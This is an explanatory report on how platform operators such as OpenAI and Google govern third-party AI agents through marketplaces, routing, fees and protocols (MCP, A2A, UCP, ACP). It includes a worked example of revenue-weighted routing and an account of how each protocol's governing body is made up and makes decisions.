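# Platform operators as unaccountable governors of AI agent ecosystems

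## How third-party agents reach users through platforms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as calling tools, buying or messaging, to reach a user's goal. A chatbot that suggests a hotel is an assistant, but it acts as an agent if it also reserves the room. The French competition authority draws much the same distinction in its opinion on the sector, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). It says an assistant becomes an agent once it can plan, coordinate other agents and operate external systems with little or no help from the user. The authority then uses the word "agent" for both kinds of product, which matters for the market shares below.

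Agents rarely do everything themselves. To book a room, an agent needs a hotel's prices, a way to pay, and perhaps another company's agent. The third parties that provide these things (agent developers, tool makers, merchants) are suppliers. Most suppliers reach users through an operator, the company or body that runs a marketplace, orchestrator, registry or protocol on which other parties' agents depend. OpenAI is an operator when a travel company's service runs inside ChatGPT, and so is Google when a shop sells through Gemini. App stores and search engines have long held a similar position, but with agents the operator's software may also choose the seller and complete the purchase. This raises the questions of how much power operators gain over businesses they do not own, and who can hold them accountable for how they use it.

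An orchestrator is software that receives a user's request, divides it into steps and chooses which agents or tools carry them out. Routing is the orchestrator's choice of agent or tool for a given task. An agent marketplace is a store or directory in which an operator lists, reviews and ranks agents or agent extensions. A registry can be as simple as a machine-readable list of names, addresses and descriptions. A protocol is a shared set of technical rules for how agents, tools and businesses describe themselves and exchange messages or payments. One company can run several of these, as Google does.

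### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find and book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a central hotel for under €900 in total. In July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence knew of no company that could complete a whole purchase for a consumer without the consumer stepping in. Agents in France sent the buyer to the merchant's site to pay. The walk-through below therefore combines parts that exist separately, some only in early programmes.

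1. The user opens an assistant, often the one that came with the phone or the office software, such as Gemini on Android or Copilot in Microsoft 365. The company that owns the phone system or the office suite decided which assistant that would be.

2. The orchestrator turns the sentence into tasks: search flights, search hotels, add up the cost, reserve, pay. The user never defined "central", or said whether a cheap flight at five in the morning is acceptable. The operator's design settles such points unless the software asks.

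3. The orchestrator looks for suppliers that can do each task, and it can use only those with a working connection. Kiwi.com, a flight-search company, opened one in August 2025, according to the travel-trade site PhocusWire. For hotels, PPC Land lists Booking.com, Expedia, Marriott and Hilton among Google's partners. Here the operator decides on admission.

4. The orchestrator sends the flight search to one supplier or to several. This is the routing decision, and with it goes a decision about how much of the user's request each supplier gets to see.

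5. Offers come back, and the orchestrator ranks them and shows a few. The operator decides what counts in the ranking and how many offers survive it.

6. The user approves the booking, or has approved it in advance by setting a limit. Google's payment layer lets agents complete purchases within preset spending limits and preferences, as Hospitality Today's *Google moves hotel bookings into the agentic commerce era* (2026) describes it. The operator decides which actions need a fresh confirmation.

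7. The agent pays, by a method that both the operator and the supplier support. In Google's version the money moves through Google Pay, using card and address details already in the user's Google Wallet, according to AltexSoft's *Google’s UCP Lets AI Book Without Sending Users Away*. The hotel remains the merchant of record, meaning the legal seller, which takes the payment and answers for refunds.

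The booking also produces data, and Google assures merchants that they keep all their customer data and relationships. In *AI agents*, the English summary of its opinion, France's Autorité de la concurrence warns that merchants lose access to data on users' behaviour when the purchase happens inside an agent. Both statements can be true, because the hotel learns the guest's name and dates while the operator keeps the record of which other hotels the guest looked at and why the guest chose this one.

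Google announced hotel booking inside AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in May 2026, but in August hotels could still only join a waiting list. It is also unclear which system will handle the bookings. *Hotels in the cart*, an opinion piece on Hospitality Net, points out that Google earlier described a system in which travellers book with a partner of their choice, and later described a different one that treats hotels much like retail goods.

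### How the protocols work

The most widely used of the protocols is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside software. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation a year later. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat assistant. A server is a program through which a supplier offers its service. The host creates one client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server.

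Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions for the model to execute. An airline might offer one that searches fares and another that holds a seat. Resources are data to read, such as baggage rules. Prompts are message templates, such as a ready-made request to plan a weekend away.

The client may first ask what the server can do. It then sends a request with the name of a tool and the necessary details, here the dates and the destination, and the server returns a result. Since the protocol version of 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so the server doesn't have to keep a session open. If the server needs further input, such as the traveller's consent to a non-refundable fare, it asks for it in its reply, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. The same version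 also puts the tool's name in the message's outer header, so a gateway between client and server can route or block the request without opening it. This helps companies control their employees' agents, and it also lets one more intermediary decide which requests reach the server.

The host controls which servers connect, enforces the consent rules and keeps the full conversation. It passes each server only the information that server needs, and servers cannot see into one another. This is a sensible protection for the traveller, since an airline does not need to read the rest of the chat, but it also makes the host the only party that can see the whole transaction. A hotel that the orchestrator passes over receives no message, so it cannot learn through the protocol that someone wanted a room.

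MCP presents a supplier as a set of functions. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025, is for suppliers that have their own agent, which can take on a goal and work out the steps. The agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a structured file with its name, its skills, the address where it accepts tasks and the kind of login it requires. By convention, the supplier puts the card at a fixed location on its website. An orchestrator that has the site's address can fetch the card, compare the skills with the task and send the work over. The card describes the agent well but only partly solves discovery, because the orchestrator must already have that address. A supplier without a famous name therefore probably needs a listing in someone else's registry or marketplace.

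The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) applies the same idea to shops. Google launched it in January 2026 with a coalition that includes Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and the payments company Stripe. Under UCP's official specification (2026), a merchant publishes a profile on its own site at `/.well-known/ucp`. The profile lists the merchant's services, how to reach them (MCP and A2A are among the options), and its capabilities, such as checkout or discounts. It also lists the payment methods the merchant accepts and the cryptographic keys that others can use to verify its messages. The agent's side also has a profile and includes a link to it in every request.

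The merchant's server then works out which capabilities the two sides share. It keeps each capability that appears under the same name in both profiles and selects the latest version that both support. If they share no version, the server removes the capability. Next it removes any extension whose parent capability is missing, and repeats this step until no such extensions remain. Suppose a hotel and a shopping agent both support discounts, an extension of checkout, but have no version of checkout in common. The server removes both checkout and discounts. Because the merchant runs this calculation, it determines, as a technical matter, which functions the agent can use.

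Capability names are based on web domain ownership, so they need no central registry. The owner of example.com can define a loyalty scheme under the prefix "com.example" without asking anyone, and the agent's platform checks that the documentation is hosted on that domain. Only the prefix "dev.ucp" belongs to the protocol's governing body.

OpenAI and Stripe took a different approach with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), released in September 2025. The merchant applies to take part, submits its catalogue as a regularly refreshed data file, and builds the interfaces that let ChatGPT complete orders and payments. OpenAI's *Key concepts* lists the file's contents as product identifiers, descriptions, prices, stock, images and delivery options. By August 2026 the emphasis had shifted, and OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* presented the protocol mainly as a way to bring catalogue data into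 ChatGPT so that relevant products appear in conversation.

Both protocols exist because agents read ordinary shop pages badly. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate by Mirakl that fewer than 1 per cent of web pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. Mirakl sells a product to address the problem, so the exact number deserves some caution. Juanjo Rodriguez, who runs The Hotels Network, told PhocusWire that Google and OpenAI have both accepted MCP while offering rival versions of everything else.

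### Who decides whether a merchant gets in

On paper, the two commerce protocols differ in whether a merchant needs permission. A merchant can adopt UCP by putting the file on its own site, without anyone's consent, but one that adopts ACP to sell inside ChatGPT must apply to OpenAI and wait for approval.

Google and OpenAI have opened their commerce standards but kept the decision about who gets access to their own users. Google runs the largest services that use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and it picks the merchants that appear there. According to Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center*, merchants build the integration, fill in an interest form and wait to be selected. Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* limits checkout to "select merchants". According to Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery*,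 a guide for shops that run on Salesforce's software, any platform can fetch a merchant's file without logging in, but each platform has its own procedure for taking merchants on. OpenAI lets anyone build with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), but merchants needed its approval to use Instant Checkout, the purchase feature in ChatGPT.

The remaining difference still has some value to a merchant. If Google rejects a hotel, the hotel's file stays on its own site, where any other platform can read it and start selling rooms. Other platforms can't read the catalogue a merchant sends to OpenAI. But the value of the public file depends on whether other platforms with many users exist and choose to read it.

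### Scale and concentration

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, which took the figure from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, breaks this down as 46.4 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 for Gemini and 10.3 for Claude. The authority uses "agent" broadly, so these are shares of the market for assistants. They are good evidence of which companies have the users, but they can't show how much trade runs through the assistants because they don't count bookings, purchases or tasks passed to other companies' agents. That trade is still small, with agents sending French shopping sites less than 5 per cent of their traffic, though the authority thinks the share could approach 25 per cent by 2030.

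Later figures differ depending on what they count. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users and that Gemini passed 1 billion monthly users in August. Gemini received about a quarter of worldwide visits to chatbot websites this autumn, and Claude's share rose from under 2 per cent to 11.7 per cent in the year to October. ChatGPT's lead is much larger when measured by sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) combines website and app use for six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10 per cent.

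Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts once for each in a tally of weekly users, but a tally of sessions gives ChatGPT seventy times the weight. The session count also probably misses much of the use of Gemini inside Google's other products. The difference matters to suppliers because, if many users keep two assistants (using several competing platforms is called multi-homing), a hotel that one operator shuts out can still reach those users through the other, provided they go there to book. The Autorité de la concurrence found that consumers and businesses often use several agents in parallel, but that technical obstacles make it hard to move data and history between them.

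On the supply side, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers at the end of 2025, and nearly 100 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with the protocol. By July 2026, monthly downloads of the main kits were close to half a billion, according to the protocol's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a rough measure of adoption because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but repeat downloads alone are unlikely to explain growth this large.

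Consumers mainly reach third-party agents through AI assistants. OpenAI added a directory of third-party apps to ChatGPT in December 2025, and Google is bringing shops and hotels into AI Mode and Gemini. Businesses mostly buy agents through firms that already sell them software or computing. Salesforce opened a marketplace for agents in 2025, and Amazon Web Services added a section for agents to its existing marketplace the same year. Large customers can also build agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore or Microsoft Foundry. Tina Schuchman, who leads engineering for Foundry, credits MCP with taking the service from dozens of integrations to thousands. Foundry offers those tools through a single connection point, where Microsoft also centralises identity checks and monitoring.

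## The powers an operator holds

An operator can hold some powers over suppliers without holding others. The body that governs a protocol can change the rules but has no users to send to suppliers. A company that keeps a registry can refuse to list a supplier, but it may never see what the listed suppliers do. OpenAI holds six powers over the businesses that connect to ChatGPT. It admits and removes them, decides which of them a user reaches, sees the traffic, sets fees, changes the rules, and can replace them with its own products. Most of the documented cases concern OpenAI, which first let outside tools into ChatGPT in March 2023 and has reorganised the arrangement several times since.

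### Admission, routing and sight of the traffic

Admission is the power to decide whether a supplier may appear on the platform and whether to remove it later. Suppliers reach ChatGPT through its Plugin Directory, which replaced the app directory in July 2026. A plugin is a package that adds an outside service, or a set of reusable instructions, to ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, developers must verify their identity and pass a review, and OpenAI may remove an approved plugin if it later finds a violation. The guidelines also exclude whole lines of business. A plugin may sell physical goods but not subscriptions, digital content or credits, so a language school can't use one to sell a subscription to its online lessons. The reasons for banning weapons and forged documents are obvious, but OpenAI gives no reason for this restriction.

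An unlisted supplier can still reach business customers, but only those who already know it. Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, explains that business customers can attach any MCP server to ChatGPT by entering its web address. Timms co-founded Drag, which makes a shared inbox for Gmail, and Drag started that way before it obtained a listing.

Once admitted, a supplier still depends on the operator's routing and ranking to send it users. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Approved ChatGPT App Not Showing in Apps Directory (Visible via Search Only)*, a developer asked about an approved app that appeared in searches but not in its category. The reply was that category pages show only "a smaller, curated set" and that approval doesn't entitle an app to appear there. In another thread, *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, developers asked OpenAI for its ranking criteria,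 and one reported no traffic. Without the criteria, that developer can't tell whether the apps were unwanted or badly placed.

The directory page matters less if ChatGPT itself chooses the plugin. Alpic, a software vendor, quotes a July 2026 notice in which OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could recommend and install plugins during a conversation, though Alpic had not yet seen this work. OpenAI makes these suggestions for plugins that it judges to have high user satisfaction and "strong real-world utility". It also forbids suppliers from writing descriptions that urge the model to prefer their plugin over another. This rule protects users from manipulation, and it leaves OpenAI as the only party allowed to influence the model's choice.

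An operator that sees the traffic knows what users asked for, which tools the model called and which answers users accepted. Under MCP the host keeps the full conversation, and OpenAI also contractually bars a plugin's server from retrieving, reconstructing or inferring the full chat log. The server may track things like query patterns only with disclosure and user control. The developer of a hotel-search plugin therefore sees only the searches the plugin received, while OpenAI also sees those that went elsewhere. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that such usage data lets the maker of a popular agent keep improving it, which can entrench the maker if rivals have no reasonable way to obtain similar data.

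### Fees, new rules and replacement

In January 2026 OpenAI set a 4% fee on Shopify merchants' sales through ChatGPT's own checkout, on top of Shopify's usual fees, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026). A merchant would owe OpenAI $8 on a $200 coat. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot charged no extra fee at the time.

An operator can also decide who ends up paying a fee. OpenAI now forbids suppliers with plugins from adding surcharges for customers who come through ChatGPT. If OpenAI charged these suppliers a commission, they would have to absorb it or raise their prices for everyone, including customers who have never used ChatGPT.

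Unlike a removal, a change of rules affects every supplier at once, including those that followed the old rules. This happened with the first generation of ChatGPT plugins. Gizmodo reported that developers had built thousands of them, including plugins for Expedia, Instacart and Kayak, by the time OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023. According to a forum notice, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not start new conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. KnowTechie quotes OpenAI's explanation that users and builders had adopted GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with their own instructions.

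OpenAI is also retiring the GPTs. Its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for affected enterprise customers, with approved deferrals until 11 February 2027. Pickaxe, which has an interest because it offers another way to publish such assistants, says administrators were notified on 11 September, three months before the standard date. Plugins, in their new form, will replace the GPTs. OpenAI is helping creators migrate, but its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT today may not have access to the plugin that replaces it, so a creator who migrates correctly can still lose part of their audience.

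The automation company Zapier lost its plugin in 2024. It now tells users that its AI Actions product is no longer under development and directs them to its MCP service. Timms thinks the present system is better than the old one and considers its use of an open standard, MCP, the biggest improvement. Timms may well be right, but suppliers had to pay for each rebuild and had no vote on whether it was needed.

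Replacement is the operator's power to offer a supplier's service itself. Timms lists uses of the 2023 plugins, and ChatGPT now handles several of them without any plugin, including web browsing, PDF handling and data analysis. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its own Data plugin, which analyses a company's business data and is listed in the same directory as outside suppliers' plugins. Under the guidelines, suppliers should offer functions that are "not natively supported" by ChatGPT, so each feature OpenAI builds in can put an existing plugin in breach of them. The worry is that OpenAI can watch the demand in each market before choosing which to enter. A built-in PDF reader is plainly convenient, though, and none of this proves that OpenAI has removed a plugin for competing with it.

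### Why open protocols leave these powers in place

*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that an operator keeps its power even under open protocols, which let any supplier build an MCP server without asking for a contract. The paper looks at companies that sell specialised AI for fields such as law, accounting and healthcare. Founders and investors have been advising these companies to "go headless", that is, to give up their own user interfaces and offer their expertise as a service that general-purpose agents can call.

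The argument starts from what a protocol standardises, which is the connection. The customer still states the request on the orchestrator's screen, and the orchestrator still chooses the tools. It brings users, tools and data together in one place, and from this it gains what the economists Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne called envelopment, the ability of one platform to absorb another's functions by drawing on a user base that both share. Hydari and Muzaffar describe three mechanisms:

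- **Absorbing functions.** The orchestrator builds its own version of what the supplier does.
- **Changing which tools the agent reaches first.** The orchestrator builds no substitute but alters the default choice, drops a category of tools, or extends the protocol in a way that suits some suppliers better than others.
- **Learning from usage.** Where the terms permit, the orchestrator trains its model on the requests it sends to the supplier and the answers that come back. Even where they don't, it can see which tools people call for, where the work breaks down and which results users correct.

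Suppose a legal publisher offers a citation checker through MCP. The orchestrator could add citation checking to its own model, make a rival's checker the default, or study the lawyers' corrections to find out where the checker fails. It could do any of this without the publisher's agreement, because it controls the screen where lawyers ask for the work. The publisher's server would still work exactly as the protocol prescribes. In a theoretical paper, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), Hydari and Muzaffar add that the supplier still depends on the orchestrator to be discovered, called and put in front of users. Money that a supplier spends on adapting to one orchestrator's ranking is largely wasted anywhere else, so spending it gives that orchestrator leverage over the supplier.

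Hydari and Muzaffar concede that contracts limit what operators can learn from customers' usage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business terms that exclude customers' inputs and outputs from training by default, and large companies increasingly negotiate such protection. They see gaps in consumer accounts, in staff use of AI tools without their employer's approval, and in any service whose default terms allow training. They also doubt that an outsider can check whether an operator is only observing usage or also learning from it.

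A negotiated partnership gives a supplier more protection than an open protocol does, such as a notice period or minimum terms. But the orchestrator can still change what a revenue share is worth without changing the percentage, by sending less traffic or rewriting the refund rules.

This is a theoretical argument, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. OpenAI's record gives clear examples of absorbed functions, and its curated category pages show that it controls what users see first. Hydari and Muzaffar explain what usage an orchestrator could observe and learn from, but they name no product that one developed this way. They also think some suppliers, such as auditors, are much less exposed than others, such as companies that extract data from invoices. An agent can draft an account reconciliation, but an audit opinion needs documented evidence and a licensed accountant's signature,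 which an orchestrator can't easily reproduce.

### A routing example

A small calculation shows how routing can earn an operator money. Suppose three agents can do a task. Agent A's work is worth 10 to the user after the price, B's is worth 9 and C's is worth 7. They pay the operator 0.5, 1 and 4 per task, in the same units. The operator gives each agent a score,

score = worth to the user + *w* × payment to the operator,

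and sends the task to the agent with the highest score. The weight *w* expresses how much the operator cares about its own revenue relative to the user's benefit.

| Agent | Worth to user | Payment | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.25 | 10.5 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

A and C have equal scores when 10 + 0.5*w* = 7 + 4*w*, so *w* = 6/7, or about 0.86. A scores highest until the weight passes that point. C then scores highest, and on every task the user loses 3 and the operator takes in 3.5 more than with A. B never scores highest, because C overtakes B at a lower weight than B would need to overtake A.

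At *w* = 1, A can win back the task by paying more than 1, which raises its score from 10 to above C's 11. The user then gets the same service as before, but the operator gets at least twice as much for the same referral. The extra is rent, income from holding a position rather than from doing more work. For any *w* above 6/7, A has to pay more than 4 − 3/*w*. This threshold is 2.5 at *w* = 2 and approaches C's full payment of 4 as *w* grows, so A's better quality saves it less and less.

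A also can't pass the extra payment on to the user when *w* = 1. If A raises its price by 0.5 and gives the money to the operator, its worth to the user falls by 0.5 and its payment rises by 0.5, so its score stays the same. The money has to come out of A's profits, which leaves A less to spend on being the best agent. Someone who checked only which agent won would find nothing wrong, because the user still gets A.

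If C wins instead, the user is unlikely to notice. C's work is worth 7, which may be a decent hotel, and the user never sees A's offer. A can't complain either, because it is never told of the task. Publishing the payments would be of limited help, because the same payments are harmless at *w* = 0.8 and leave the user 3 worse off at *w* = 0.9. The choice flips at the weight equal to the gap in worth divided by the gap in payment. An agent worth 9.9 that pays 1 would beat A at any weight above 0.2. An operator with a weight of 0.3 would therefore always pick the best of A, B and C, but would still steer users toward higher-paying agents when the agents were closely matched. Experimenters can look for this steering by varying the payments and watching which agent wins.

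If the operator owns C, the 4 is its profit on the sale rather than a fee, and the same formula describes self-preferencing, an operator's better treatment of its own service. A ranking system trained partly on revenue could also acquire a weight like *w* without any engineer choosing it. When OpenAI launched its checkout, it stressed that its product rankings were impartial, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. In the terms of this example, OpenAI promised that *w* was zero, which neither shoppers nor merchants could check from the results they saw.

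### How far competition restrains operators

A counterargument is that an operator that steers its users badly will lose them, because many people use several assistants, suppliers can join several platforms, and many companies offer good models. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, gives this view some support. Shopify's merchants could switch each AI channel on or off separately. InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) noted that their products would appear in answers with links either way, so a merchant could refuse the 4 per cent fee on ChatGPT sales and keep much of the benefit.

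Few merchants took part in OpenAI's Instant Checkout. Shopify's president told investors on 3 March 2026 that only about a dozen were selling through AI tools, Retail Systems reported. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* cites a Shopify figure closer to 30, out of millions of merchants. Shoppers were lukewarm too. Walmart's purchases inside ChatGPT had a conversion rate three times lower than purchases that sent the shopper to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). In March, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Keyword that the first version had lacked flexibility, and that merchants could now use their own checkouts while it concentrated on product discovery. Instant Checkout remains available as a beta for selected marketplace partners.

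The fee may not explain all of the low uptake, because most Shopify merchants could join only from 26 January, about five weeks before the count. Still, merchants and shoppers had real alternatives, and OpenAI gave way on most of the checkout, though it kept control of the product ranking. Merchants and shoppers could respond because a fee and a checkout page are easy to see. A merchant can compare 4 per cent at OpenAI with nothing at Google, but it has no similar way to compare how the two rank its products.

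OpenAI also returned to payments. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a way for agents to pay with the user's card through businesses' existing systems, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Owen (2026), in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, relays a CNBC report that OpenAI is initially taking no cut of these purchases. Competition may have kept the fee at zero, though new services often start free.

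Open protocols help suppliers use several platforms. Timms's company runs one MCP server with 47 tools for both ChatGPT and Claude, whereas a 2023 plugin worked only in ChatGPT. Supporting several orchestrators, as Hydari and Muzaffar advise, makes it easier for a supplier to survive a bad decision by one operator. It helps much less when users stick to one platform, since a hotel on five platforms still needs ChatGPT to reach a traveller who asks only ChatGPT.

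How easily users can switch agents is therefore crucial, but there is little evidence on it. The Autorité de la concurrence says people commonly use several agents because basic versions are free and some agents suit particular jobs. It relied on what companies told it in a consultation and gives no switching rates. It also distinguishes using two agents from replacing one with the other, which is harder. A private user who leaves loses past conversations and the project spaces that store standing instructions, which matters because an agent answers better when it can draw on earlier information about the user. A company may face retraining, new integrations, security approvals and a contract with years left to run.

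Some operators offer tools to carry this memory across. Since March 2026 Anthropic has promoted one in which the user asks the old agent what information it has about them, using a prompt that Claude supplies, and pastes the answer into Claude. Gemini offered something similar in France from about May. The Autorité points out that the old agent's maker could block such exports with an instruction to its own software. The tools are also better suited to switching completely than to using two agents in parallel, so they give little help to people who use both, who could most easily compare operators.

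In the routing example, suppose switching operators sets the user back 60 in lost history and relearning. If the current operator's steering loses the user 3 per task, switching is worthwhile only if the user expects more than 20 further tasks of this kind and the new operator steers less. The user also has to know about the loss to have a reason to switch. If the operator took only 0.1 per task, the user would have to expect more than 600 further tasks for switching to be worthwhile.

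Rival models make it easier to start a competing assistant. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200, so a newcomer can rent one instead of training its own. The Autorité found that the performance of the leading models is converging, though real gaps remain. It also found no direct network effects, since ChatGPT does not get better for one person just because a friend uses it too. OpenAI and Anthropic became large without owning a phone operating system or an office suite.

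Every company that answered the Autorité's consultation stressed the importance of access to users, and one said that reaching users was often a bigger obstacle than the quality of the model. A newcomer that rents an excellent model still has to compete with the assistant that comes with the phone. If it connects to another company's office software, it may get more limited access to documents and calendars than the built-in assistant has. It also depends on the model's supplier, which may be a direct competitor and can raise the price.

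For now, many shoppers check the purchase themselves. The Autorité cites a survey for Fevad, the French e-commerce federation, in which 57 per cent said that wanting to keep full control was an obstacle to letting an agent buy for them. Someone who pays on the merchant's own site has a chance to notice a poor offer. The Autorité expects data portability to become a central issue if each user comes to rely on a single agent.

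## Who controls the protocols

Open protocols make it cheaper for a supplier to work with several operators, but their writers can favour some suppliers over others. Agents may also need a registry or an identity service to find each other and check whom they are dealing with, and whoever runs it can leave an agent out. The owner of the most widely used software has power too, because a rule has little effect until that software follows it.

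Suppose a group of hotels wants the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) to carry a guest's accessibility needs. The protocol's technical council can accept or reject the new field. If it rejects the field, the hotels can define it under a name of their own but not an official one. Google then decides whether Gemini ever fills the field in, so the hotels could receive bookings with it left blank even if the council accepts it.

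### What an open licence covers

In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. MCP's governance rules put its code and specification under the Apache License 2.0, so anyone may fork them, meaning copy, change and republish them. A company that dislikes MCP's direction can do this without asking, and nobody can take the existing version back. But the licence doesn't give anyone a vote on the next official version, cover the protocol's name, or require ChatGPT or Claude to accept a fork.

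The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) specification ties capability names to web domains, so a fork may copy the official checkout word for word but has to call it something like "com.example.shopping.checkout". If a merchant lists only the fork's checkout and Gemini lists only the official one, the names don't match and the two sides have no checkout in common. The merchant can list both, but the fork's version has no effect until a platform with users adopts it. According to the protocol's *Governance* document, Google holds the ucp.dev domain as custodian for the Governing Council.

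Chaffer argues in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that a handful of gatekeepers will decide which agents can operate if agents depend on central registries to prove who they are. Chaffer prefers credentials that agents can take from one platform to another. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol moved toward this in March 2026, when its first stable version added signed Agent Cards, which let an orchestrator verify who issued a card. But a valid signature is no evidence that an unknown booking firm is honest, so operators will probably keep their own lists of trusted suppliers.

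### Seats, votes and fees

The Agentic AI Foundation charges its Platinum members $350,000 for a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board, or $370,000 if they don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation. It limits the tier to eight members, and all eight places are taken. It's FOSS lists the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. Silver membership starts at $5,000 for a small company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates but have no vote. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, is an Associate, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation expands to 190 member organizations*.

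Each Platinum member also has a representative on the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee. According to the foundation's *Project proposals*, a new project needs an absolute majority of the committee and then the board's approval.

A Platinum seat doesn't come with a vote on MCP's text, however. Under MCP's rules, no places are reserved for companies, and individuals earn them on merit. Six Core Maintainers steer the specification. Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and can veto any decision. Delimarsky works at Anthropic, according to an April announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), and Soria Parra helped create the protocol there. Anthropic gave the protocol away, but people with close ties to the company still have final authority over it. The rules treat maintainers as individuals, but an outsider can't easily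 tell whether a decision reflects a maintainer's own judgement or an employer's.

The Tech Council of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) decides technical changes by majority vote, and its seats belong to companies. Under the rules as they stood in April 2026, Google and Shopify, the founders, each had four of the twelve members, and the other four came from other organisations. In one copy of the rules, only Google's and Shopify's members elect those four, while in another, from the UCP repository, the whole council does. Under both versions, the founders had eight of the twelve votes and could pass anything they agreed on. Five other companies then joined, according to PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026), and the council grew to sixteen. Google and Shopify now have half the votes, so together they can still block any change but need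 one more vote to pass one.

The Governing Council can veto the Tech Council's decisions and add or remove its members, also by majority. Google and Shopify each have one of its three votes. The third belongs to an elected member, but Google casts it by proxy during the first year, which gives Google a majority. If the expansion left these terms unchanged, Google alone could overturn a decision that all twelve Tech Council members from other companies supported. UCP launched in January 2026, so the proxy should lapse early in 2027.

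OpenAI and Stripe jointly govern the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). They decide by consensus, have a procedure for escalating disagreements, and describe a neutral foundation as a future step. Anglera's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)* describes the protocol as still in beta under those two companies. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* also lists Meta as a founding maintainer, but neither source lists a merchant in such a role.

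Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among the founding organisations. On 17 August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), promises governance "that no single participant controls" but doesn't explain who votes on A2A's specification or how.

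The other bodies also differ in what they publish and in where a losing side can turn.

| Body | Final say | Cost of taking part | What becomes public | Where a losing side can turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF, on new projects | Governing Board | From nothing (no vote) to $350,000 or more (guaranteed seat) | Technical Committee meetings, open to observers | The board's approval is the last step |
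| MCP | Two Lead Maintainers | No fee for maintainers | Notes on proposals; maintainers record decisions and discussion on a shared Discord server | Core Maintainers, then Lead Maintainers |
| UCP | Governing Council | A signed contributor licence | Tech Council minutes within a week, with possible redactions; quarterly Governing Council summaries | A Tech Council member can ask the Governing Council for a review |
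| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | A signed contributor licence | Changelog in a public repository | Escalation within the project |

None of these routes leads to anyone outside the project. A hotel chain that lost an argument over UCP would need a Tech Council member to take up its case, which Google and Shopify would then review.

### How a change gets decided

UCP's dispute over identity linking is an example of this process. Identity linking lets a shop recognise the customer behind an agent, so a hotel, for example, could apply a guest's member rate. UCPChecker, a company that tests shops' UCP files, followed the debate in *UCP Tech Council expands*, using the minutes of six Tech Council meetings held between 6 March and 17 April 2026. The proposal, number 354 in the public repository, builds on OAuth 2.0, a common standard that lets a user grant one service access to an account at another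 without sharing the password.

Members disagreed about how to write the permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. They could nest narrow permissions inside broader ones, keep a flat list, or put the details in a separate configuration map. A flat list for a hotel might contain "view bookings" and "change bookings" as separate entries. The council favoured the flat list but had not yet adopted it, and the minutes of 17 April still describe an active debate. Google and Shopify then held eight of about twelve seats. Etsy, Target and Wayfair also had seats, but shoppers had no representative.

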